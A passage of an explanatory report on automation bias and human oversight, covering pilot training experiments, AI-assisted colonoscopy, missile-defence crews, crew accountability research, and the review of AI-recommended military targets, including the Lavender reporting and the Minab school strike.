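Casner, Geven and Kent Williams had already shown that testing pilots on familiar emergencies can make them look better prepared than they are. Their experiment, which the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society summarised in *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), gave 18 working 747 pilots a set of emergencies in a simulator. All 18 responded correctly when the emergencies matched those in training, but the pilots often struggled or made critical errors when the same emergencies arose in unfamiliar ways. *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress* identifies the emergencies as a stall, a sudden change of wind near the ground and an engine failure on take-off, and reports that surprised pilots also took longer to respond.

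Pilots therefore knew what to do once they knew what was happening. Geven pointed out that ordinary drills skip the step of recognising an emergency, because the pilot already knows which one is coming. Tests that use the same drills skip it too, so an airline's pilots can pass every test and still be unable to recognise an emergency. Patriot crews in 2003 had the same problem with the Army's timed drills.

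Researchers in the Netherlands then tested whether less predictable practice would help. They had 20 airline pilots fly a simulated light twin-propeller aircraft, very different from the jets they flew at work. All the pilots practised handling engine and rudder failures for about half an hour. Ten knew in advance what would fail and repeated the same exercises in blocks. For the other ten, the researchers mixed up the failures, varied their timing and the wind, and at first said only that something would go wrong.

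The pilots then took off from a new airport. An engine gradually lost power and the rudder lost most of its effect. Nine of the ten who had practised unpredictably landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten who had practised predictably. Four pilots in the predictable group lost control.

The group given unpredictable training was slower to identify some of the failures during practice. An instructor who judged the two courses by trainees' response speed in practice would have picked the wrong one.

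The benefit did not extend to a separate surprise test, in which the airspeed indicator slowly drifted away from the true speed and the two groups did about equally well. Varied practice with engines and rudders had apparently taught pilots more about those systems without making them better at handling surprise in general. This fits the narrow effect that Bahner and colleagues found when they exposed people to an automated aid's failures, although with ten pilots per group the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. The pilots also took the tests straight after practising, so the experiment can't show how long the benefit lasts.

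Other experiments suggest that the training method matters less than whether it teaches pilots to recognise the problem. TNO (2022), a Dutch research organisation, compared ways of teaching stall recovery and found few significant differences, though one method seemed to make pilots better at telling stalls from other events. Flight Safety Foundation describes a study in which airline crews faced a scenario modelled on accidents like Air France 447, with iced-over probes and a brief stall indication. It reports that identifying the problem was the most important factor in whether crews succeeded, and that targeted training helped startled crews get through the first moments of confusion.

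That confusion is partly involuntary. *Relationships Between Pilots’ Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance* found that the more strongly pilots were startled in a simulator, the more slowly they processed information. Training can't reliably prevent this, so a good procedure has to give a startled person something simple and safe to do while they work out what is wrong.

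### Doctors working without their AI

Medicine offers a rare chance to measure unaided skill in real work. During a colonoscopy, a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspected adenomas on the screen as the camera moves. Hospitals track each doctor's adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies that find at least one adenoma.

In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres had done without AI, before and after the centres began using it routinely. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) in the three months before and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) in the three months after. This appears to be the study behind the 6% drop that Bengio and colleagues cite. The drop was six percentage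 points, or about a fifth of the original rate.

The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 1.6 percentage points to a fall of 10.5, so the true change could be fairly small. Neither the periods nor the patients were assigned at random, so the patients examined without AI in the second period may have been healthier to begin with, or something else may have changed between the seasons. Budzyń and colleagues still found a lower rate after adjusting for other factors, but could adjust only for what they had measured.

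Even if AI caused the drop, the doctors may not have lost any ability. Three months is a short time for an experienced specialist to forget what an adenoma looks like. They may instead have got used to the software marking growths, and searched less actively when it was off. The detection rate would fall in either case, so it can't show which happened. Doctors who had lost ability would need retraining, but if they had only got into the habit of waiting for the marker, regular sessions without the software might help.

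The evidence remains thin. *Augmentation or erosion?* found no other study that directly measured clinicians' unaided performance after they had used AI, and *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy* urges caution in interpreting this one. A Norwegian team has followed it up with a prospective trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, which measures the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. The trial includes doctors with different levels of experience, which is useful because a trainee who has always had AI could fail to develop a skill that an experienced colleague has but stops using.

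Practising without automation can also put people at risk. Randomised trials have found that the software raises detection rates, although some studies of routine care have not. If it does help, a patient whose doctor switches it off to maintain their own skill is more likely to leave with an undetected growth. The risk is smaller when pilots hand-fly with passengers aboard, and airlines can move the riskiest practice to a simulator.

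### What a missile-defence crew can practise

A pilot who switches off the autopilot can still fly the plane, though the job is harder. A Patriot crew could not intercept a ballistic missile without automation, however much it practised, because the interception is too fast and complex for people to control. The crew's choices come earlier, when someone sets the mode and decides what the software may fire at, or in the few seconds when an operator can still stop it from firing.

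The crew still has to understand the automation, and in this respect Asiana 214 closely parallels the loss of the Navy F-18 in 2003. The Asiana pilot pulled back the thrust levers, and the missile crew's tactical director ordered the launchers to ready. Both actions were routine, but because of the mode each system was in, they had effects that neither person intended. The FAA recommends that pilots practise with different combinations of settings. This would suit missile crews too, and they could do it safely in a simulator.

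Identifying aircraft leaves more room for human skill. Patriot and Aegis both let operators identify tracks by hand, and a crew may have several minutes to do it. Operators must keep a picture of the airspace in mind, compare sources and notice when one doesn't fit. These tasks are close to the mental skills the 747 pilots had trouble with, while working the console is closer to the handling skills they kept. If the comparison holds, a crew could look fluent at its controls long after it had become poor at judging what was on the screen. Commanders should then expect to refresh crews' judgment more often than their console skills.

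Operators could practise on real air traffic. One of them, at a spare console that cannot fire, could identify tracks with the software's labels hidden and then check the answers against those labels. This would be a safe way to apply Bainbridge's suggestion that operators control a plant by hand for part of each shift. Nearly all the tracks would be friendly or civilian aircraft, so crews would still need simulated attacks to practise identifying missiles.

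When one blockage corrupted every airspeed reading, the pilots had to use other evidence, such as the aircraft's attitude and engine power. Some simulated attacks should include a second source that shares the software's mistake, so that trainees also have to look for other evidence.

Missile crews also lack the steady feedback that doctors get. A hospital can calculate a detection rate from ordinary work and notice within months if it falls. A missile battery may go through a whole deployment without a real attack, so its record may not show whether the crew can still identify aircraft. Its commanders can find out only by testing the crew on tracks whose identity they already know.

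## Crews, culture and accountability: whether people speak up and are heard

Such a test can show whether an operator recognises a mislabelled airliner, but not whether the operator would tell a superior who has already decided to fire, or whether the superior would listen. In a crew, the person who doubts a label is often not the one who decides what to do about it.

### How airlines taught crews to challenge the captain

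On 28 December 1978 a United Airlines DC-8 circled near Portland, Oregon, for about an hour while the captain dealt with a landing-gear fault. The first officer and the flight engineer both mentioned the falling fuel level, but neither told him plainly that they had to land at once. The engines ran out of fuel and the aircraft crashed, killing ten people. The NTSB found that the captain had not responded properly to his crew's remarks about fuel, and that the other two had either missed how serious the problem was or failed to convey this to him.

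The accident helped persuade airlines to adopt crew resource management, which trains pilots to use everyone in the cockpit as a source of information and a check on mistakes. United began the first comprehensive programme in 1981. In the modern version, one pilot flies and the other is assigned to monitor. A junior pilot who points out an error is therefore doing an assigned task, and the captain has less reason to hear it as criticism. Callouts make speaking up easier still. The monitoring pilot must say a short standard phrase when, for example, the speed drops below a set margin, so they don't have to judge whether the problem is worth mentioning.

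First officers learn to escalate if the captain doesn't react. They start by asking a question, then state the danger plainly, then propose an action, and finally take the controls. Many airlines have a two-challenge rule, under which the monitoring pilot takes over if the other pilot fails to respond sensibly to two challenges.

Without such rules, first officers can wait too long. In a simulator experiment that Harper, Kidera and Cullen reported in 1971, captains pretended to become incapacitated late in the approach, and about a quarter of the flights hit the ground because the first officer did not take over. Ute Fischer and Judith Orasanu later found that captains tended to correct a colleague with a command, while first officers tended to give hints, which a busy captain can easily miss.

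The captain's habits also affect what the crew can contribute. Johnson's *Human Error and Group Work* quotes research in which the captains of more effective crews stated more of their plans aloud and asked for more information. When a captain announces a plan, the rest of the crew can compare it with what the aircraft is doing.

There is better evidence that this training changes behaviour than that it prevents accidents. In 1994 the NTSB reviewed 37 major US airline accidents and found failures to monitor or challenge in 31, but it had no comparable figure for flights that landed safely. A 2008 meta-analysis by Paul O'Connor and colleagues combined 16 evaluations of crew resource management. It found large improvements in attitudes and behaviour and a moderate one in knowledge, but too little research on whether the training prevented accidents. That would be hard to establish, because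 accidents are rare and aircraft have improved in many other ways.

An air-defence crew could adopt the callouts with little effort. For example, anyone who receives an order to bring launchers to ready could be required to reply with the current engagement mode. In the F-18 case, the tactical director would have learned from that reply that his order would let the system fire.

### The Navy's research after the *Vincennes*

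The US Navy studied the same problem in larger teams. McCarthy, Johnston and Paris, in *Toward Development of a Tactical Decision Making Under Stress Integrated Trainer*, trace this research to the *Vincennes* shootdown and the attack on the *Stark*. The Office of Naval Research sponsored the programme, TADMUS, which concentrated on the combat information centre, the room where a warship's crew puts together a picture of what is around the ship. Each person sees part of the picture, and the captain depends on what they pass on.

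In one series of experiments, researchers simulated a five-member command team on an Aegis ship. They taught team members to recognise signs of rising stress and then to send each other information before anyone asked for it. In one version of the training, the leader also gave short, regular summaries of how they saw the situation. Teams given this training improved significantly and outperformed a control group.

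Sending information early saves time on questions and answers. The leader's summaries may be more useful for catching errors, because they reveal what the leader wrongly believes. A sailor who hears the captain call an aircraft "descending" can say that the screen shows it climbing. But the experiments measured how well teams coordinated and performed, not whether a junior member would contradict the captain. A team that has learned to ask fewer questions may also pass a mistake along more efficiently.

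A crew that speaks up freely still needs displays that let someone see the problem, and the programme worked on these as well as on training. Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996), in *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system*, tested experienced decision makers in crowded coastal scenarios and found that existing equipment supported them poorly. They built a prototype display to help officers recognise familiar patterns and work out explanations for what a track was doing.

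Teams can also practise for when their usual way of working breaks down. *Training adaptive teams* compared three kinds of training for 26 teams flying simulated drones. Some teams followed a standard procedure, and in others the members learned each other's jobs. In the rest, trainers disrupted the normal ways of coordinating so that the team had to find new ones. These teams significantly outperformed the others in tests of how they adapted to new situations. This kind of practice would have been of some use to the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, because the crew's communications equipment had not arrived.

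*Coordination restructuring in team training*, a study of emergency medical teams, similarly found that when coordination became disordered, high-performing teams combined standard behaviours with speaking up and monitoring, while low-performing teams showed less initiative. This is a correlation, and the better teams may have had more attention to spare for monitoring.

### Why two people at one screen are not two checks

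A second person could guard against automation bias, because one operator may catch a false label that the other overlooks. Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA, describes a direct test of this with 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs.

The students flew a simulated aircraft, keeping it on target while watching gauges and a map. An automated aid announced most events that needed a response, but it missed six and gave a wrong instruction six times. The students knew the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right. In each pair, a "pilot" steered and pressed all the buttons, while a "co-pilot" helped to monitor and worked through multiplication problems.

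The pairs did no better than the people working alone. Across the experiment, participants missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. If each member of a pair had a 31% chance of missing an event (1.85 ÷ 6) and they checked independently, both would miss it about 10% of the time.

| | Average in the experiment, out of six | Expected from two independent checkers |
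|---|---|---|
| Missed events that the aid did not announce | 1.85 | 0.57 |
| Followed wrong instructions from the aid | 3.25 | 1.76 |

The estimate assumes that all events were equally easy to catch, and that a crew member who noticed a problem would always persuade the other. Even so, the gap is large, and with 48 crews of each size the experiment should have detected an improvement of this kind.

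Two people can make the same mistake if they rely on the same automated aid, because both will be misled when it fails to alert them. On Asiana 214, both pilots believed that the autothrottle was controlling the speed. People may also put in less effort when someone else shares the job, which psychologists call social loafing. Skitka cites an earlier experiment in which people working in groups of three made more than twice as many errors spotting brief flashes on a screen as people working alone.

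The co-pilots had to do arithmetic, which may have made the result worse than it would be with a dedicated monitor. Students meeting for one session also don't represent an airline crew well. But a companion simulation with professional pilots also found automation bias in two-person crews, though it had no solo pilots for comparison.

Skitka also tried three kinds of instruction. Participants told they could check the aid followed an average of 3.84 of its wrong instructions, and those told they must check it followed 3.31, which was not a significant improvement. A third group learned about automation bias and the errors it causes, and followed 2.59. Adding the word "Verify" to every message on the screen made no difference. *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, 2000), the journal version of the work, reported that none of the instruction reduced errors of omission.

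Bahner and colleagues found roughly the reverse with staged failures, which reduced omission errors but not commission errors. Crews may therefore need both kinds of training. Explaining the bias seems to help people question an instruction in front of them, but it may do little to keep them watching for something the system has failed to report.

A second operator is a real check only if that person has different evidence or a different task. In an air-defence unit, one operator could look at flight schedules and another unit's radar before seeing the software's label, then say what the track appears to be. The order matters because someone who hears "missile" first may look for evidence that the track is a missile.

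### Which kinds of accountability help

People who relax when they think someone else is responsible may also relax when they think the machine is. In another of Skitka's experiments, with 39 people using the automated aid, those who felt that it relieved them of responsibility made more errors of omission (a correlation of 0.44) and commission (0.66). Cummings similarly warns in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* that military software could erode accountability if it weakens users' sense of moral responsibility.

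Whether holding people accountable helps depends on what they have to answer for. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick told students in a similar simulation that they would have to justify different aspects of their performance. Those accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of both kinds. Accountability for accurate steering or quick responses did not have this benefit. Patriot's timed drills before 2003 held crews accountable mainly for speed and correct procedure.

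Accountability imposed by an experimenter worked less well with professional pilots. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Telling the pilots they would be accountable had no significant effect, but those who said they felt accountable for their performance and use of the automation were more likely to check it and made fewer errors. The researchers found this pattern only after the experiment, and careful pilots may both feel more accountable and check more.

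Just reminding people that a decision is theirs seems to do little. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes hiring research in which such a reminder did not help users of an AI tool, but showing them several ratings for each candidate instead of one overall score did.

These results are easier to reconcile if accountability works by making people expect to have to explain their reasoning. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, reviews research showing that accountability helps most when people know about it before they decide and do not know what their audience thinks. If they know the audience's opinion, they can just agree with it, which is easier. This is a problem for armed forces, because a lieutenant usually has a good idea of what the battalion commander wants to hear.

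Wilkins also asked whether accountability works with no authority figure in the room. He had 40 people play a game with an automated partner and told half of them that an interview would follow. Expecting an interview changed both players' scores and how many resources people shared with the partner. It did not significantly change how prepared they felt to justify their decisions, so they may not have felt more accountable. Wilkins found few other studies of accountability and automation, and none established how long the effect lasts, which matters because an effect that fades within a few hours would be little use on a long, quiet shift.

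Organisations can judge people by their results or by how they reached them. In a ten-month forecasting tournament with more than 1,000 participants, judging forecasters by results improved their accuracy more than judging their reasoning did, but judging their reasoning made them share knowledge more effectively. Forecasters regularly find out whether they were right, while missile crews rarely do. A crew judged only by results could therefore skip every check and still have a perfect record. Its commander can learn more by picking a few ordinary tracks each week and asking what the crew checked and why.

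### Can good habits prevent accidents?

Some organisations seem to manage this kind of scrutiny all the time. In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, began studying how aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear power had so few serious failures despite being so hazardous. They called these operations high-reliability organisations.

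Researchers studying an aircraft carrier found a strict hierarchy for routine matters and a much looser one when aircraft were landing. During landings, authority moved to whoever knew most about the immediate problem, and even a junior sailor who saw a hazard on deck could stop a landing. Several people also watched each landing from different positions, so their judgements were more independent than those of two operators at one screen.

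Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe later described the attitude shared in high-reliability organisations as mindfulness. People there expect things to go wrong, distrust simple explanations, and defer to expertise over rank. Hawley calls this attitude "intelligent wariness" and considers it close to what prudent use of Patriot would require. He says Patriot units were not high-reliability organisations in 2003 and still were not in 2017.

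Charles Perrow was more pessimistic. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex, so that small failures can combine in ways nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled, so that one failure leads to the next before anyone can step in. Complexity requires people on the spot to use their own judgment, but tight coupling requires them to follow central instructions quickly and exactly. Perrow thought no organisation could fully meet both demands. An air-defence crew faces this conflict when it doubts a label and has a minute to act.

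Scott Sagan tested the two theories against the history of US nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He expected the record to favour the optimists, but found many near-accidents. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, for example, operators at a radar station in New Jersey reported a missile launched from Cuba towards Florida. They had been running a test tape that simulated such an attack when a satellite appeared over the horizon, and they confused the two. No explosion followed, and the alarm passed. Equipment and practice meant to improve the warning system had helped produce a false warning.

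Sagan also argued that backups can make people less careful, since each person expects someone else to catch a mistake. The behaviour of Skitka's pairs fits this. Sagan added that organisations have internal politics, and that people who fear blame hide errors that others could learn from.

The dispute is hard to settle with safety records. The Berkeley group studied organisations that had done well without comparing them to similar ones that had done badly, so it could not show that the habits it observed caused the success. A long safe record may also be partly luck. Perrow argued that accidents are inevitable but did not say how often they would happen, so no number of safe years can refute his theory.

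Both theories could be partly right. Good habits could make accidents less frequent even if the structure of the system makes them impossible to eliminate. Hawley recommends the habits of high-reliability organisations, but he also says that incidents like those of 2003 will always be possible and calls them normal accidents in Perrow's sense. He adds that wariness is hard to sustain, and that several of the successful organisations had to create subcultures that put them at odds with their parent organisations. Patriot crews would also have to develop these habits without the daily feedback that carrier crews get from launching and landing aircraft.

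### How practice drifted from the rules over northern Iraq

On 14 April 1994 two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. The weather was clear, and an Air Force radar plane with 19 crew members was controlling the airspace. Scott Snook, an Army officer and organisational researcher, studied the case in *Friendly Fire* (2000) and found no single error big enough to explain it.

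He found instead that each group had departed a little from the written plan. The plan required fighters to sweep the zone before other aircraft went in, but Army helicopters often entered earlier. Inside the zone, the helicopter crews also kept using the IFF code meant for flights outside it. Controllers on the radar plane had tracked the helicopters and spoken to them, but the plane's crew had come to divide its work in a way that left nobody clearly responsible for the helicopters. Most of these habits were convenient and had caused no trouble for a long time.

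Snook called this "practical drift". People write detailed rules for situations in which many units depend closely on each other. On most days the units hardly affect each other, so each adopts whatever works locally. The units don't see each other's shortcuts and assume everyone else still follows the written rules. When they suddenly do depend on each other, those assumptions are wrong. The F-15 pilots believed no friendly aircraft could be ahead of them because the plan ruled it out.

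The fighter pilots also had a second check that failed. The lead pilot flew past the helicopters, identified them as Soviet-made Hinds, and asked his wingman to confirm. The wingman replied that he had two aircraft in sight. The lead pilot took this as confirmation, but the wingman later said he had not meant to confirm the type. He had heard the word "Hind" before he looked, and he assumed the lead pilot was sure. He was the more senior officer, so fear of a superior doesn't explain why he said nothing more. A standard callout that required him to name the type he saw, or say he could not tell, might have exposed the doubt.

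Snook worked backwards from a disaster, which makes drift look more dangerous than it usually is. Practice drifts from the rules in most organisations, and some shortcuts are better than the rules they replace. His account still suggests that a commander can check for drift before an accident by watching a normal shift and comparing it with the manual. Where they differ, the commander has to change either the practice or the manual and tell the other units.

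### Short assignments and promotion

People need experience to notice that normal practice has changed, or that a track looks odd. Patriot units had trouble building that experience. Armed Forces Journal describes them as "very turbulent places personnelwise". Two ongoing wars caused some of this turnover, but the Army's ordinary assignment system caused a considerable amount. Research suggests that operators of such systems need several years of full-time work to become fully competent, but the Army usually moved them on before then.

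Frequent moves don't always harm safety. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts found very high turnover on aircraft carriers as well, and thought it had some benefits. The crew was always training someone, newcomers asked why things worked as they did, and people carried good ideas from ship to ship. However, newcomers on a carrier worked daily beside experienced petty officers, while a Patriot newcomer could be learning from someone who had arrived only a few months earlier.

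Crew members do not have to know each other well to work well together. Airlines routinely put together pilots who have never met and rely on standard procedures to make them a team. In three studies of military aviators, standard training in specific team behaviours improved coordination more than keeping the same people together did. Rotation therefore probably harms a missile crew more by removing people who know what normal air traffic looks like than by breaking up friendships.

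Promotion can add to the problem. US Army officers advance by moving through a range of posts, so one who stays at a console to become an expert may fall behind. Promotion also depends on evaluations written by superiors, so a lieutenant who holds fire against a commander's wishes is challenging someone who will help decide the lieutenant's career. If the track turns out to be an airliner, the lieutenant may get credit. If it turns out to be a missile in an exercise, everyone will see the lieutenant's mistake. A lieutenant who agreed with both the software and the commander would have shared the blame for any error. Commanders can change these incentives by praising a well-reasoned challenge even when it proves wrong.

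### Who takes the blame

After the F-18 loss, the Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because it decided he had enough evidence to abort the missile after launch and had not done so. Hawley thinks the reprimand was unwarranted and calls the finding an obvious case of hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable once it has happened. Investigators who know that the missile hit a Navy jet can easily pick out the clues that the director had only seconds to find among everything else on his screen.

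Hawley adds that the crews in both shootdowns did what the Army had trained them to do and what their commanders encouraged. His team was careful not to blame them too much and, according to Armed Forces Journal, traced their mistakes to earlier decisions by software engineers, trainers, testers and unit commanders. The Army board also looked beyond the director, criticising Patriot's developers and users for "blind faith in technology". Unlike a reprimand of one named officer, though, criticism of a whole community need not affect anyone's career.

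The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls an operator in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's account, the operator takes the blame for an accident despite having little control over the technology, and this protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. She uses the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and Air France 447 as examples. Managers and other outsiders may be especially likely to blame the operator unfairly if they overestimate how much a person could have added to a system that usually performs better than people do.

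Some operators do deserve blame. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* distinguishes people who follow a system without checking easily found contrary evidence from those who know of such evidence and follow the system anyway. It suggests that the first group may be negligent. By this test, the Patriot crew in the Tornado case looks less negligent, because it had no easy way to see the wider airspace. The test fits the F-18 case poorly, because the director did not intend the system to fire at all. An investigator has to ask what evidence the operators could easily have found and how much time they had to use it.

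Blame also affects what an organisation hears about before an accident. In 1974 the crew of a TWA airliner misunderstood an approach clearance and flew into a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people aboard. A few weeks earlier, a United crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

The US government set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System soon afterwards. MITRE's *Automation in Aviation* describes it as voluntary, confidential and non-punitive, and researchers have used its reports to study problems with automation. NASA runs it, so pilots don't send their reports to the agency that can suspend their licences. The protection does not cover crimes or deliberate violations. The reports are useful because they reveal problems that nobody had thought to count, but the number of reports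 can't show how common a problem is because reporting is voluntary.

A similar reporting system might have helped with Patriot. The near misses of 1991 were passed on only as anecdotes, and the Army's procedures did not reflect the misclassifications seen in later tests. A crew that had almost fired at a friendly aircraft had useful information about the software, but reporting it meant admitting to nearly making a terrible mistake. Non-punitive reporting still allows the kind of accountability that helped in the experiments, since operators can be required to explain a decision without being punished for an honest error.

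### What Petrov's decision proves

The best-known case of an operator who doubted a machine is that of Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel. On 26 September 1983, he was on duty at the centre that monitored early-warning satellites when the system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm. He was right, and investigators later concluded that the satellites had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as missile launches.

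Petrov doubted the alarm because it showed only five missiles, and he expected a real attack to involve hundreds. He also knew that the system was new and did not fully trust it, and ground radar showed nothing. He thought his engineer's training had helped, and said that colleagues with a purely military background might have passed on the alarm. Still, he later put the odds that the alarm was real at about 50%.

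Petrov's decision shows that a person under extreme pressure can use knowledge from outside the system to reject its warning. It also supports teaching operators how the software works and what a real attack would look like. But Petrov did not control any weapons. He reported to others, who would have had to assess the warning and decide whether to retaliate. They might also have rejected it, so nobody can know whether he prevented a war.

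One success is also weak evidence of how often people in his position would get it right. The case is famous because he doubted the system and was correct. Had he dismissed a real attack, his reasoning might have looked much the same, and people would remember his decision as a catastrophic failure to follow orders. Judging a policy of relying on individual dissent would require knowing how other officers responded to false alarms and how they would have responded to real attacks.

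Suppose that 70% of duty officers would recognise such a false alarm, a figure invented for illustration. That would be far better than most participants did in the automation experiments, but the officers on duty would still have only about a 17% chance of catching five separate false alarms in a row. A second warning system that works on a different principle, such as ground radar, gives the next officer something more reliable than intuition to use.

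Petrov's superiors praised him at first, but by his account they later reprimanded him for failing to keep the log during the alarm. He said he had been holding a telephone in one hand and an intercom in the other. Officers who heard how he was treated would have had little reason to expect a reward for acting as he did.

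## Overseeing AI that recommends targets

Petrov had to judge a handful of alarms from one warning system. The staff of an air campaign may have to judge hundreds of recommendations a day from a decision-support system, which is software that recommends or ranks options and leaves the formal decision to a person. They usually have more time to decide than a missile-defence crew, and no weapon fires unless they act. But while Patriot's software labels objects that have already appeared on radar, targeting software also influences which places the staff consider.

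### From a database entry to a strike

Suppose an old database entry describes a walled compound as a naval headquarters. The compound goes through several stages of the targeting process before anyone attacks it. Armed forces divide up this process differently, but doctrine can require an independent check at each stage.

| Stage | What happens | What doctrine can require |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The software takes in the entry along with satellite images and other reports | A fresh look at any entry older than a set age |
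| Nomination | The software ranks the compound against the commander's aims and proposes it as a target | The age and origin of the evidence, shown beside the recommendation |
| Verification | An analyst checks that the compound is what the entry describes | An analyst who starts from new evidence, before seeing the entry's label |
| Legal review | A lawyer considers whether an attack would be lawful | A separate account of the civilians nearby, from someone outside the targeting team |
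| Approval | A commander decides whether to attack | Reasons in the commander's own words, and a way for anyone earlier in the chain to stop the strike |

Most of these people do not establish the facts for themselves. If the compound was a naval headquarters but has since become a clinic, and the analyst misses the change, the lawyer may give a sound opinion about attacking a headquarters, and the commander may approve the strike for good reasons. In British practice, a legal adviser considers whether the force could lawfully strike and a policy adviser considers whether it should, as an essay in War on the Rocks explains, but both answers depend on what the building is.

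US doctrine requires commanders to distinguish military from civilian objects, but it does not require them to order target vetting, the check most relevant to AI-recommended targets. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes vetting as a test of whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate.

### How many recommendations a staff can check

A staff may also lack the people to check everything. The share it can check is:

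(reviewers × minutes each has) ÷ (recommendations × minutes per check)

For example, if a proper check takes 30 minutes, 20 reviewers working 12 hours each can check 480 recommendations. If the software makes 1,000, they can check 48% of them.

| Change to the example | Share checked |
|---|---|
| The software makes 2,000 recommendations | 24% |
| Two people check each recommendation separately | 24% |
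| Each check takes 14.4 minutes | 100% |
| There are 42 reviewers | 100% |
| The 20 reviewers have 25 hours each | 100% |

Software that produces target lists faster therefore reduces the share checked, unless the organisation also adds reviewers or gives them more time.

Whether to shorten the checks depends on how many errors the shorter ones would miss. Suppose that ten of the 1,000 recommendations are wrong and that a 30-minute check has a 70% chance of catching an error (both figures are invented). Reviewers who check 480 recommendations at random will catch three or four of the ten errors. Checking all 1,000 for 14 minutes each will catch more only if the shorter check still has more than a 34% chance of catching an error.

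Reviewers could instead start with the riskiest recommendations, such as those based on old entries or close to housing. If eight of the ten errors are among the 480 they check, they will catch five or six. Four or five mistaken strikes will still go ahead, so a commander who finds that unacceptable has to approve fewer strikes or find more reviewers.

The War on the Rocks essay calculates that 1,000 strikes in 24 hours, a widely cited figure for the war with Iran, leave about 86 seconds for each decision. But that is the average interval between strikes, and reviewers can spend much longer on each one. Twenty reviewers working in parallel around the clock would each have nearly 29 minutes per strike, and staff can prepare many targets before a war begins.

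### The dispute over Lavender

A staff can also check 100% of an AI system's recommendations by making each check trivial. In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that Israel's military had used an AI system called Lavender to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. His sources were six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was male. The sources put the system's error rate at about 10%.

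The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and described its systems as tools for analysts, who must examine each target independently. The 20-second figure comes from one officer's account of his own work, so it doesn't show how long reviewers usually took. *The Triage Trap* (Talbert, 2026) treats the reporting as politically contested and uses it only to illustrate the pressures on reviewers.

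If the officer's account is accurate, 20 people working at his pace could approve 43,200 recommendations in 12 hours. Under the formula, the share checked would be 100%, although confirming someone's sex provides almost no evidence of whether they are a militant. Doctrine therefore has to require a check and define what it involves.

### Maven and the war with Iran

The Maven Smart System, made by the US company Palantir, combines more than 150 kinds of data to help commanders plan and run operations. War on the Rocks reports that Maven ran Anthropic's language model Claude during the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior US officials, the Pentagon used Maven to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons.

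Maven saved staff a lot of time. Bloomberg's investigation, published in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), reports that staff spent hours preparing lists of proposed targets in earlier conflicts, but before the attack on Iran they did much of this work in several minutes.

Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, said AI helped his staff process large amounts of information, while people made the final decisions on what to attack and when, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*. His statement officially confirms that AI supported targeting in the war, but not that it contributed to any particular strike.

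Published accuracy figures for Maven are old and may not describe the system used in 2026. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data from a 2024 report, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, its accuracy fell below 30%. These figures also cover only object recognition. Software could recognise every building in an image and still pass on an outdated record of what one of them was for.

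### The strike on the school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) gives the UN fact-finding mission's count of 157 dead, including 123 children. Other counts reach about 180.

The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound. Unnamed officials who took part in the Pentagon's internal inquiry told Bloomberg that US records still classified it as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Satellite images show a wall between the school and the base by 2017, and a football pitch and play markings in 2018. One analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database.

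The uncorrected record went into Maven with other potential targets, and the site came out as one of the recommended targets for the first day. The officials said the Trump administration's demand for an overwhelming assault had left less time to finalise the list. Some Centcom staff expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, though it is unclear why. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

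If these accounts are right, some staff relied on Maven for a check that its maker did not consider part of the system's role. Doctrine could have prevented the misunderstanding by naming the person who had to confirm the age of each record.

Other checks may have been missing. The Decoder reports that Centcom reviewed its targets before the war, but that it is unclear whether Centcom used the optional vetting process. A former senior intelligence official considered it unthinkable to skip vetting for the first day of a campaign. Bloomberg's sources said no specialist in preventing civilian harm had reviewed the site. Such reviews had become routine, though not mandatory, and it is uncertain whether one would have raised doubts about this site.

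### What officials have confirmed

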